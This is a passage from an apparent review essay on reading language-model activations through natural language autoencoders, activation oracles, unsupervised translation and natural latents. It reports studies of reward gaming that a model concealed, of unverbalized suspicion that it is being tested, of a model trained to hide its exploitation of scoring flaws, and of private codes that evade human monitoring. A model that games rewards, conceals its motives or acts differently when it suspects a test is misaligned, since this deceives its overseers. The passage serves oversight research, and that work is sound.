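For every *h*, the scrambled networks rebuild the same activation as the originals, so the loss is the same too, however much data the researchers use. A preference for simpler networks wouldn't rule out the scrambled ones either, because they would be exactly as large and as complicated as the originals. Each model has a table that converts words to numbers and another that converts numbers back to words, so an engineer could exchange "gone" and "safe" by swapping their entries in these tables, provided that neither word is in the fixed prompts.

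Putnam's permutations also rely on two changes that cancel out, but both happen within the interpretation, so every sentence keeps its truth value. Here the owner reads the description before the reconstructor makes the second change. She takes "safe" in its ordinary sense, so the difference is answer-changing.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the objective doesn't require a description to be readable or related to the activation's meaning. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, put the problem in terms of reference. A description can pick out the right activation without being true of it, just as Paul's phrase "the man with a martini" can pick out a man who is drinking water. In their example, a description links a state to words like "sorry", then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Someone could replace the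 second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class. The score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt activation.

### What keeps the text in English

Two other parts of the training connect the descriptions to ordinary English. The first is a warm start, before the verbalizer and reconstructor train together. Claude Opus 4.5 summarizes many snippets of text. The verbalizer learns to produce each summary from the target's activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

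The second is a penalty for drifting. As Šekrst and Geld explain, it measures how far the verbalizer's probabilities for the next word have moved from what they were after the warm start. Suppose the verbalizer initially gives "gone" a probability of 0.9 and "safe" a probability of 0.1. Leaving these alone costs nothing, while exchanging them gives a penalty of:

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 1.76

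The exchange doesn't improve the reconstruction, so even a small weight on this penalty makes the original pair score better. But the penalty only discourages drift, and a misleading phrase could still win if it improved the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty.

The warm start was necessary because, in early experiments without it, some runs produced garbled text even as the FVE rose. With it, the descriptions stayed readable, but their writing quality still declined steadily during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further training would probably lead the two models to communicate in a way people can't read, though the researchers haven't seen this happen.

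### Charity in the warm start

The prompt for Claude's summaries included an instruction to focus on what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" where the text ends. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that this "deliberately leads the witness". The instruction is close to Grandy's principle of humanity, under which an interpreter attributes to her subject what she would think in its place. Claude is the interpreter here, and its only evidence is the text the target was processing.

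This could start the verbalizer off as something like a human simulator. Suppose the camera reports look normal, but the target has detected signs of tampering and represents the diamond as gone. Claude reads the same reports, misses the signs, and writes that the diamond is safe. If this happens often enough, the verbalizer learns to write "safe" both when the diamond is there and when a thief has taken it and faked the reports.

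Joint training partly discourages this mistake. The reconstructor can't rebuild two different activations from one description, so the loss is lower when the verbalizer describes them differently. But the loss itself doesn't favor the true description. For a theft, the verbalizer could write "The reports are fake", but it could also write "The diamond is safe and the night is quiet", as long as it used that sentence only for thefts. The true description may still be easier to learn, because both models began as copies of a model that already connects its internal states with English words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite evidence that models have some ability of this kind before any special training.

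In the warm start, words therefore get their initial meanings through charity, and training on reconstruction then changes how the verbalizer uses them. Davidson's interpreter also starts with charity and then revises, but she does so when a translation conflicts with what she knows about the speaker and the situation. Training changes the verbalizer only in ways that help rebuild activations or keep it close to the warm start.

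The researchers concede that the summaries introduce unknown biases. They tried to reduce these by using mainly ordinary text, which has no assistant whose hidden motives Claude could speculate about, but they did not study the effect carefully. Joint training after the warm start raised scores for all three Claude models in five tests where the researchers knew what information to expect. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6 on one set of yes-or-no questions.

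### Looking for private codes

If the reconstructor relies on a code hidden in the exact wording, rewording a description should ruin the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points, and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop from rewording didn't grow during training.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found much the same with a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. A model that had played no part in the training rewrote the descriptions. The typical rewrite moved the rebuilt activation only 2.1% as far as swapping in a description of a different conversation would have. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far. But one rewrite in twenty moved it more than 25% as far, and a person couldn't tell which ones by reading them.

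Paraphrasing would expose a translator and reconstructor that had swapped only the words "gone" and "safe". If someone changed "The diamond is safe" to "The diamond is secure", the swap would no longer apply, and the reconstructor would rebuild the wrong activation. But if the swap covered every way of expressing the two ideas, the reconstructor would rebuild the right activation from any paraphrase or French translation, even though these would be as false as the original description.

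Private codes occur, at least in small models. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained autoencoders on stories and marketplace scenes made from templates, so every fact was known. Joint training produced private codes in all five standard runs, even though it started from correct descriptions. The reconstruction came to depend on false wording, and one code used a claim about something the target hadn't read yet.

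To expose the codes, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained with that verbalizer. With the original reconstructor, altering the coded wording made the reconstruction worse 53% to 89% of the time. With the independent one, the rate fell to between 8% and 23%, while true claims mattered as much as before. A second reconstructor is useful because it has not learned the code that the first pair developed. But if both reconstructors learned from the same biased summaries, they could share the bias.

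Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model so that simple probes can read chosen facts from its activations. In the artificial scenes, the codes then disappeared and the descriptions of those facts were almost always true. On a pretrained model with 160 million parameters, the descriptions were almost never true without the extra training and true about 45% of the time with it. Engineers have to choose the facts in advance and supply the correct values, which they can't do for thefts that nobody has noticed.

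### Mostly true themes and often false details

People can check a description's claims about the input by reading the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that many of these claims are false, and call this confabulation. Most of the false claims are still related to the text. For example, the description for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions for several neighboring words were more reliable than claims that appeared once.

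The researchers therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes. Themes are enough to notice that a model keeps representing a user as Russian. They are less useful to the vault's owner, who can't learn a detail like "the diamond is gone" from a theme like "diamonds and security cameras".

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved. This makes sense if most details hardly affect the reconstruction. When Dingeto altered 1,517 specific claims one at a time in descriptions from a released autoencoder, only about 2% of the changes made a noticeable difference. The true share is probably higher, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

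Denamganaï used the reconstructor as a judge. Of two descriptions, the winner was the one whose rebuilt activation was closer to the original.

| The verbalizer's description against | How often it won |
|---|---|
| A description of a different conversation | 320 times out of 320 |
| A copy of itself with one claim made false | 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50% |

The second result is so uncertain that it may be no better than chance. The only change in one false copy was from "trademark" to "copyright". On average, a change like this increased the error in the rebuilt activation by 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. Denamganaï calls this underdetermination, because the description identifies the conversation but leaves open which account of it is true. These tests covered only claims that a person could check against the conversation,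 so the results might be better or worse for claims about what the model believes or intends.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded true claims directly by having another model judge the claims in each description. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For instance, a description of a notice about a Korean language program began with "Academic event or presentation announcement". Rewarding true claims only in the last 50 steps made the descriptions considerably more accurate and only slightly vaguer.

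The judge checked claims against the text and its likely continuations. It ignored claims about the model's inner state because it could not check them. This training therefore makes a verbalizer more accurate about the input, but perhaps not about the model's beliefs.

### Editing a description to steer the model

Researchers can edit a description to change the target's state and see how the target responds, as with an interchange intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended with "grab it". The description of its activation at the line break suggested that it planned to end the next line with "rabbit". They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description and changed related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They then rebuilt an activation from each version of the description, subtracted one from the other, and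 added the difference to the target's activation.

If the change was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house". The method worked about half the time. Some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest the plan may be spread over several words, or matter more at another layer.

This test could expose a code that survives paraphrasing. If the verbalizer and reconstructor used any wording for "mouse" to mean "rabbit", and vice versa, the description of a plan to write "rabbit" would mention a mouse. Changing the mouse to a rabbit in that description would then push the target towards writing "mouse", when the edit was meant to push it towards "rabbit".

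In a second experiment, a user asked for an odd number, but the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalized, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it hadn't simply put the answer into the model. The original behavior depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

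Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edited state could also be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output, either of which would respond to the edit in the same way as a belief. In the vault example, changing "gone" to "safe" might stop the model from calling the police, but this wouldn't show whether the model had believed the diamond was gone or had only considered the possibility.

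### Does the model think it is in a test?

A model may behave better when it suspects a safety test, so researchers want to detect suspicions that it doesn't mention. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions at 50 random points in each response, and a grader flagged the response if any description showed signs that the model suspected a test. They report that this flagged 16% of responses in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned any suspicion. It also flagged 26% of problems in a well-known set of coding tasks, but less than 1% of real conversations.

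No one knows what the model believed in these cases, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect its suspicions and checked whether the measurements changed as expected. Pushing the model's activations towards a representation of being in a test raised the measured rate, and pushing them away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all eleven tests.

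The measure moved as predicted, but it isn't calibrated. The rate depends on how many points the researchers sample, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model suspects a test 20% of the time. Suppose the grader wrongly flags one description in 1,000, and its errors are independent. If the researchers sampled 50 points per response, the grader would flag about 5% of responses in which the model suspected nothing. If they sampled 500, it would flag about 39%. The method can also miss suspicions. In a test that gave Claude an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the method detected less suspicion than Claude openly expressed, apparently because few of the 50 points fell near the remarks expressing it.

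Šekrst and Geld point out a rival translation, since a state meaning "this prompt looks artificial" would have moved in the same way as one meaning "this is a test". Researchers could try prompts that look artificial but aren't tests, such as an exam question pasted in by a real student. But if the state is active there, it could mean "artificial", or it could mean "test" and the model could be mistaken. Davidson's interpreters had the same choice with the woman who called emeralds blue. It would help to see what else the state does, for example whether it makes the model more careful about rules that only a tester would check.

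### Asking an activation questions

An open-ended description of an activation may leave out what the owner wants to know. Šekrst and Geld worry that if a description doesn't mention a suspicion or motive, a regulator might take that as proof that the model doesn't have one. An activation oracle avoids this problem by answering a specific question about an activation.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used about a million examples to train language models to describe activations in English. Some examples were questions about instructions the target model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, the trained model had to predict the words just before or after those that produced the activations. The correct answers all came from the text or its existing labels.

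Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models with secrets. In one test, called Taboo, the target model gives hints about a secret word but never states it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internal states. But they warn that oracles often guess wrong, and give an answer even when they have little basis for one.

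The answers also depend on how someone asks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into oracles and found that simple rewording shifted scores by up to 10% in either direction. Asking "Why did the assistant answer with this?" could give a different result from asking whether the assistant had ethical concerns. If they had asked an oracle whether the model took its user for a Russian speaker, the question might have prompted it to guess "yes". The autoencoder's description mentioned Russian without that cue, so it is better evidence.

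An oracle can give correct answers without reporting anything that the target has worked out. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem called text inversion, in which an oracle recovers the original text from the activations and then answers from that text. The vault's owner can already read the camera reports and wants to know what the model has concluded from them.

### The describer's own knowledge

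Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested for this problem in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They call information privileged if investigators can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They first repeated, without activations, an existing test that asks for facts such as a country's currency. A language model given only the text and the question was right 64% of the time on average, the same as a verbalizer given the target's activations. With a different model, the language model given only text did better, scoring 68% to the verbalizer's 61%. Good scores on this test therefore don't show that a verbalizer has learned anything from the activations.

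They then trained target models on biographies of invented people. A verbalizer that had never seen the biographies had to work out facts about these people from the target's activations. The table shows how often one type of verbalizer, trained to answer questions, got a person's country of origin right.

| What the target had learned | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Facts that fit stereotypes about each person's name | 72% |
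| The same kinds of facts, shuffled among the people | 3% |
| Made-up facts about people with made-up names | 0% |

The verbalizer seems to have been guessing from the names. When the target had learned the shuffled facts, the verbalizer's answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched those facts. With the made-up facts, it got none of the people's favorite foods, drinks, sports, music or games right.

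Li and colleagues also tested the reverse case, in which the verbalizer knew the made-up facts and the target didn't. A faithful verbalizer should have failed, but this one named the right favorite food 45% of the time. Some of its correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since there were at most ten possible answers. The researchers concluded that the verbalizer was reporting its own knowledge. In the vault example, a verbalizer that knows thieves often replay old footage might write "the footage is a recording" about a model that has noticed nothing wrong.

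Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled test and got a more encouraging result. The prompts contained only a person's name, and the oracles had never seen the biographies. On three open models, the oracles answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training. On Claude Haiku 3.5, they answered correctly 35% of the time. Most of the answers were wrong, but some of the information must have come from the activations.

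A test of natural language autoencoders shows that the two sources are hard to separate. Anthropic researchers trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed supposed flaws in the systems that score AI models during training. They also trained it to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so. Anthropic reports that AI auditors with an autoencoder discovered the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

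The text used to train the autoencoder didn't mention the Oxford study. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the verbalizer from a copy of the target model, so both had learned about the study. A description that mentions the study is therefore good evidence that the target knows about it, but weaker evidence that the target was using that knowledge at that moment, because the verbalizer could have supplied it. In Chalmers's terms, an auditor looking for a hidden motive may need to know only the target's standing beliefs, while the vault's owner wants to know its active judgments, meaning what it is concluding now.

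### What longer training improves

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions reveal things that a model doesn't report when asked. They gave passages to the model Qwen3-8B and asked it about the author's age, native language or historical period. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately when it saw descriptions of its own activations than when it saw the passage itself. The activations apparently contained information that Qwen didn't use in its ordinary answers. The more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the passages alone, so a stronger model could infer this information from the text.

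Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions could explain a mistake. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answers marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When it chose the wrong answer, they removed the mark and asked again to see whether the mark had caused the mistake. A judge then tried to work out the cause from the description. The judge's performance stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of their changes to the method helped much. They suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

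Descriptions of how Qwen solved math problems, and of when a passage was written, improved early in training and then got worse, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing think training may replace details useful to an auditor with details that help more with reconstruction. An engineer who picks the autoencoder with the lowest loss may therefore not get the most informative one.

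Researchers can also use a verbalizer to describe what fine-tuning has changed. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted an original model's activations from those of a version trained to play Taboo, and gave the difference to a verbalizer. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models they tested. Subtracting the activations removes much of what the two models share, including the input, but researchers need an earlier model that lacks the secret.

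Anthropic has used autoencoders in its pre-release safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It tries to confirm what they suggest by other methods before fully trusting it. Lindsey (December 2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading what they write. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitoring methods that inspect a model's activations directly.

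## Finding a translation from structure alone, and concepts with no human word

Each readout described so far starts from something that people or another model supplied, such as labels, contrast pairs or Claude's summaries. Cryptographers can sometimes work out both a message and its key without such help, if they have enough text in the unknown cipher. If interpreters could do the same with a network's states, they wouldn't need to train readouts on human answers, which include mistakes.

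### The cryptographer's constraint

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought interpreters are in much the same position as cryptographers. The blog post *on the nature of purpose*, which discusses his correspondence with the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, quotes his comparison with a crossword. A setter can devise a small crossword with two complete solutions, but only with great effort. Using everything people have said in every language to build two equally good versions of Google Translate that disagreed would be far harder. Dennett concluded that anyone who finds one reasonable way to decipher a text has, in practice, found the only one. He called this the cryptographer's constraint.

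This is a claim about what is likely, so it doesn't contradict Quine, who argued only that rival translations are possible. Dennett also accepted that possibility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him saying that "there can always be a tie for first" between two interpretations of an agent.

In a draft letter to Dennett, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1986) wrote that he expected any reasonably elaborate robot to have just one interpretation. Philosophers had imagined a chemistry book that was also a novel in some other language. McCarthy thought this about as likely as a philosopher dying because all the air molecules happened to rush away from his nose. He believed that real examples of double meaning are rare, and that they either depend on some symmetry in the problem or have two meanings that differ only in a minor detail.

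### How much text determines a key

McCarthy was relying on work by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had calculated in the 1940s how long a message must be before it has only one solution. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for some other letter throughout the message. There are 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so it takes log₂(26!) ≈ 88.4 bits to specify one. (A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options.)

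A cryptographer can eliminate keys because most strings of letters aren't English. If all strings were equally likely, each letter would carry log₂(26) ≈ 4.7 bits. English carries only about 1.5 bits per letter, because readers can often guess the next letter from the ones before it. The difference of 3.2 bits is the redundancy of English. On average, each extra letter of the message divides the number of wrong keys that still produce sensible English by 2^3.2, or about 9. For a message of *N* letters, this leaves roughly:

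wrong keys that still work ≈ 26! × 2^(−3.2*N*)

| Length of message | Wrong keys that still produce sensible English |
|---|---|
| 20 letters | About 22 million |
| 28 letters | About 0.4 |
| 40 letters | About one in a trillion |

Many of the 22 million keys give the same message, because they differ only in letters that the message doesn't use. Pommerening calculates in *Theoretical Security* that the expected number falls to one when *N* is 88.4 / 3.2 ≈ 27.6. Shannon called this length the unicity distance. It matches experience fairly well, since cryptographers can often find several solutions to a message of 20 letters but rarely more than one to a message of 30.

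The unicity distance is an average, and McCarthy knew of exceptions. One is the French sentence "Le prisonnier est mort, il n'a rien dit" ("The prisoner is dead, he said nothing"). McCarthy said it had a second solution and left it as a puzzle. One answer is to change "mort" to "fort", which makes the prisoner strong instead of dead. The sentence contains only one *m* and no *f*, so nothing else changes.

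The sentence has 30 letters, which is more than the unicity distance, and 29 of them can be deciphered. But the last one determines whether the sentence means that the prisoner is alive. A state that represents a theft might be hard to translate for the same reason. If thefts are rare, the state is rarely active, and a long record of ordinary days would show little about what it means.

### What the calculation takes for granted

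The cryptographer knows the message is in English, and all the redundancy in the calculation comes from English. An interpreter has no collection of correctly translated network beliefs to show her what the result should look like. She could assume the translated beliefs will resemble a sensible person's, but this is the principle of charity again, and it fails in the same cases.

Redundancy also has to distinguish one key from another. Suppose a vault's system writes X or Y in a log each day, and one of them means that the diamond is in the vault. After 30 days, the log contains 20 Xs and 10 Ys. An interpreter who knows that the diamond is in the vault two days out of three can conclude that X means "in the vault", with odds of 1,024 (2¹⁰) to 1. If the diamond is in the vault half the time and each day is independent of the others, the odds stay at 1 to 1 however long the log gets. McCarthy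 had this kind of symmetry in mind. Statistics alone can't rule out a relabeling that leaves all of them unchanged.

The key must also be short compared with the message. If a cryptographer intercepts "WNAIW" and knows that the sender shifted each letter by a different amount, the message could be "RIVER", "WATER" or any other five-letter word. A longer message doesn't help if the sender uses a new shift for every letter. A readout that builds a new dictionary for each run of the network has the same freedom, and so do the most flexible alignment maps.

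A linear probe has a much shorter key. If an activation has 4,096 entries and the probe has one 8-bit weight per entry, the key has 32,768 bits. If each activation narrowed down the possible keys as much as a letter of English does, we would need about 10,000 activations. Researchers can easily collect that many, although nobody knows how much redundancy an activation has.

The hardest problem for readouts is that a network may contain more than one sensible message. A reader who commented on *on the nature of purpose* gave the example of dog whistles, remarks that mean one thing to most listeners and another to a few. The vault predictor may represent both where the diamond is and what a person watching the footage would think. Both would translate into reasonable English. An interpreter who followed Dennett's advice to stop at the first reasonable solution might settle on the human simulator.

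### Translating whales

Translation software can learn to translate between English and French without any examples of translated sentences. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, asked when this could work for a language as foreign as the calls of sperm whales. The theory starts with several assumptions:

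- A correct translator exists. They imagine a mermaid who is fluent in both English and whale, and they count any departure from her translations as an error.
- The mermaid's translator is one of the candidates that the software considers.
- No two whale messages have the same translation.
- The software has a prior, meaning an estimate of how plausible any English text is as a translation. It never gives zero probability to a correct translation.

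The software then picks the candidate that makes the translations of all the recorded messages most plausible overall.

They give a small example with Welsh. Suppose we have three Welsh sentences, "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". We also know four facts in English: sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat mysids (tiny crustaceans). "Bwytaodd" is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only "siarc" appears twice in one sentence, and only sharks eat their own kind, so "siarc" means "shark". "Eog" is the only other animal word that appears with "siarc", so it must mean "salmon". Salmon eat herring, so "bennog" means "herring".

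The method works here because each animal has a different place in the food web. If trout and salmon had the same prey and predators, we could swap "salmon" and "trout" in the translation, and more Welsh sentences about who eats whom wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Goldwasser and colleagues turned this example into a mathematical model with random webs of facts. The English web has *n* things in it, and the whales talk about *r* of them. Each thing is connected to about *d* others, and α measures how far the two webs agree, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. If the software has *m* whale sentences, its error rate is very likely to be at most some constant multiplied by:

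log *n* / (α²*d*) + (1/α) × √(*r* log *n* / *m*)

The second term shrinks as the software gets more sentences. The first doesn't depend on the number of sentences, because it comes from ambiguities like the one between salmon and trout. It is small only if *d* is much larger than 1/α², which is 4 when α is 0.5 and 100 when α is 0.1. The less the two webs agree, the more connections each thing needs. Richer languages are therefore easier to translate, which fits Dennett's argument.

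A second model makes no assumptions about grammar. It supposes only that some texts, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", are nonsense in both languages. If a fraction α of all texts is nonsense of this kind, the error rate is at most a constant multiplied by:

log(number of candidate translators) / (α × number of texts)

As in Shannon's calculation, a translator that takes more bits to specify takes more text to identify. Suppose there are as many candidates as there are keys to a substitution cipher, 10% of texts are nonsense, and the software has 100,000 samples from a language with at least 1.6 million texts. By the full version of the theorem, the error rate is then below about 4% with 99% probability. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed languages with ambiguities that the samples almost certainly leave unresolved, which proves that no method can do much better in every case. The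 theorems show that the data are enough to identify a good translator, but finding it could take an impractical amount of computing.

The prior can catch some subtle mistakes. Suppose a whale says that it has just come back from the reef, and later that there were a lot of sea turtles at the reef. A bad translator changes the first "reef" to "ocean basin". The language model GPT-3 assigned the two versions of the first remark about equal probability. With the remark about turtles added, the correct version was about 10,000 times as probable. Changing "reef" to "basin" in both places didn't fully hide the mistake, since turtles don't live deep in the ocean. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that implausible combinations like these will eventually expose a bad translator.

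This argument is less reassuring for the vault, where a thief has deliberately made the false story consistent. Most people would find "The diamond is there and the night is quiet" more plausible than "a thief has replaced the footage with a recording", so a method that picks the most plausible translation will tend to favor the first. The theory doesn't rule this out, because it requires only that the true translation have some probability under the prior. The owner could use a prior that treats thefts as more likely, but she would need to know roughly how often they happen. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

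### Translating between models

Neural networks offer a better test than whales because researchers can check the results. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Two models may give the same text completely different lists. Jha, Zhang and colleagues built a translator called vec2vec, described in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). It converts one model's embeddings into another's, and was trained without any examples of the same text embedded by both.

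It learns from two unrelated collections of embeddings, one from each model. A network converts each embedding into a shared format, then converts it from there into the other model's format. Training rewards it for:

- producing embeddings that a second network can't distinguish from the other model's real ones
- getting back the original embedding after translating it there and back
- keeping similar texts similar and different texts different

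Translating there and back is a weak test by itself. A translator could swap the topics "cats" and "tax law" in one direction and swap them back in the other, just as a verbalizer and reconstructor could swap "gone" and "safe". The other two requirements make this difficult. Tax law and cats have different neighbors, and people write about them at different rates, so swapping them would disturb the pattern.

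Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two sets of a million short passages from a collection of questions and Wikipedia answers. They then translated embeddings of new passages and checked whether each result was closer to the right embedding than to any of 8,191 others. The table shows three of the 20 combinations they tested. "No translation" means comparing the two models' embeddings directly.

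| From and to | No translation | vec2vec, on passages like those in training | vec2vec, on medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0% | 99% | 60% |
| GTR to E5 | 0% | 84% | 1% |
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last pair was easy because both models were built from the same earlier model, and their embeddings were already similar. For pairs with little in common, translation found the right passage 82% to 100% of the time. Training was unstable, so the researchers ran it several times for each pair and used the best result.

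This is strong evidence that structure alone can determine a translation, at least between models of this kind. If the embeddings had a symmetry like the one in the log of Xs and Ys, vec2vec could have found the right translation only by luck. But the translations were much worse on medical records, which were unlike anything in the training data. When translating from GTR to E5, the right record ranked 1,414th on average, which is better than chance but of little use. The hardest cases for a readout for the vault would also be unfamiliar situations.

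An embedding also represents the meaning of a text, not whether a model believes it. "The diamond is safe" has an embedding whether or not the diamond is safe. vec2vec could translate that embedding perfectly from one model to another without revealing whether either model believes the sentence.

### Do models converge?

vec2vec works only if different models organize texts in much the same way. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, according to which models become more alike as they grow, because they are all learning about the same world. Jha and colleagues propose a stronger version for models with the same training objective and the same kind of data. They conjecture that such models share so much structure that researchers can learn to translate between them without any matching examples.

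Later evidence on convergence is mixed. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) aligns embedding spaces with linear transformations, which suggests that the models' spaces differ by little more than a change of axes. But *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that common measures of similarity give larger networks higher scores because of their size alone. After a correction for size, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Networks trained on images still placed the same items close together as networks trained on text did, but at different distances.

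The weaker finding is more relevant to the vault because the translation has to connect two kinds of data, the footage the predictor learned from and the words the owner wants as an answer. Agreement about neighbors might be enough to match the predictor's states for diamonds with sentences about diamonds. It would be less useful for telling "the diamond is there" apart from "the camera shows a diamond", because these are close neighbors in both kinds of data.

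Convergence doesn't show which representation to read, either. A perfect translation between two models would match the first model's representations of truth and popular opinion to their counterparts in the second, but the interpreter would still need to know which was which.

### Natural latents

Experiments can show that two systems have similar concepts, but not that they had to. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give conditions under which one system's concept must be recoverable from another's. They present this as a response to Quine's observation that models with identical predictions can have completely different internal structures.

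They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same things and agree on how probable every observation is. Each of them explains the observations with latents, which are hidden variables that nobody observes directly. We split the observations into two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and consider two properties that a latent might have:

- **Mediation:** once we know the latent, *X*₁ tells us nothing more about *X*₂. The latent accounts for everything that the two parts have in common.
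- **Redundancy:** we can work out the latent from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

A natural latent has both properties. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can work out the temperature from the molecules in either of two well-separated regions. Once we know it, we can't learn anything more about one region from the details of the other.

The main theorem is that any latent with mediation determines any latent with redundancy. If each part of the evidence reveals the temperature, then the parts have the temperature in common. Bob's latent accounts for everything the parts have in common, so it must contain the temperature, even if Bob has no word for temperature and divides up the world completely differently.

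Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's latent also has mediation, and they prove that she can then be sure of recovering it from Bob's only if it is natural. Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent, because *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once we know *X*₁. To be sure of recovering her latent, Alice must therefore be able to recover it from *X*₁ alone, and by the same argument from *X*₂ alone. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents, it also follows that the two correspond exactly, so there is only one correct way to match them.

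### A coin, and a vault

Exact natural latents are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell prove versions of their theorems that allow small errors. In their example, Carol has a biased coin whose bias she doesn't know. She flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

| Latent | Does it account for everything the two batches share? | Does either batch reveal it? |
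|---|---|---|
| The coin's exact bias | Yes | Only to within about three percentage points |
| The side that came up more often in the first batch | No | Almost always |

The bias has mediation, because the flips are independent of each other once we know it. The more common side has redundancy, or very nearly, because it will usually be the same in both batches. The theorem therefore implies that the bias almost determines the more common side. Suppose Bob thinks in terms of exact biases, and Alice only in terms of whether a coin favors heads or tails. She can translate his concept into hers, because a coin with a 70% bias towards heads almost certainly favors heads.

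The translation fails only when the coin is nearly fair. Averaged over all possible biases, the uncertainty about the first batch's winner, given the second batch, is about 0.06 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. If each batch contained only one flip, neither would reveal much about the bias or the other flip, and the theorem would guarantee very little.

In the vault example, *X*₁ and *X*₂ could be the footage from two cameras. Whether the diamond is in the vault is redundant information on most days, because either camera alone reveals it. If the predictor's latents account for everything the two cameras have in common, they must also contain this information. This supports an assumption behind the direct translator, that some map exists from the AI's picture of the world to ours.

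The guarantee is weakest when a thief has tampered with both cameras. Suppose the cameras show a diamond every day, but it is gone on 1% of days. The average uncertainty about the diamond, given the footage, is only 0.08 bits, which is hardly worse than for Carol's coin. But all the error could fall on the days of the thefts. The concept "the cameras show a diamond" avoids this problem because either camera is always enough to tell whether it is true. The theorem therefore gives a better guarantee for the concept that a human simulator uses than for the one the owner cares about.

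The owner could choose different evidence, such as the scale under the pedestal or the insurer's inspection of the diamond in March. Either would reveal the theft if the thief can fool the cameras but not the scale or the insurer. The theorem would then apply to the scale and the inspection, provided that the predictor models both and agrees with the owner about how probable their results are. A system that predicts only footage may not meet these conditions.

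Like Lewis's naturalness, this idea favors some concepts over others, but it depends on statistics instead of fundamental physics. It still requires a choice, because both agents have to divide the observations into the same parts. The theorem also shows only that Bob's latent contains Alice's, so she would still need an alignment map to find hers within his.

### Concepts that nobody has named

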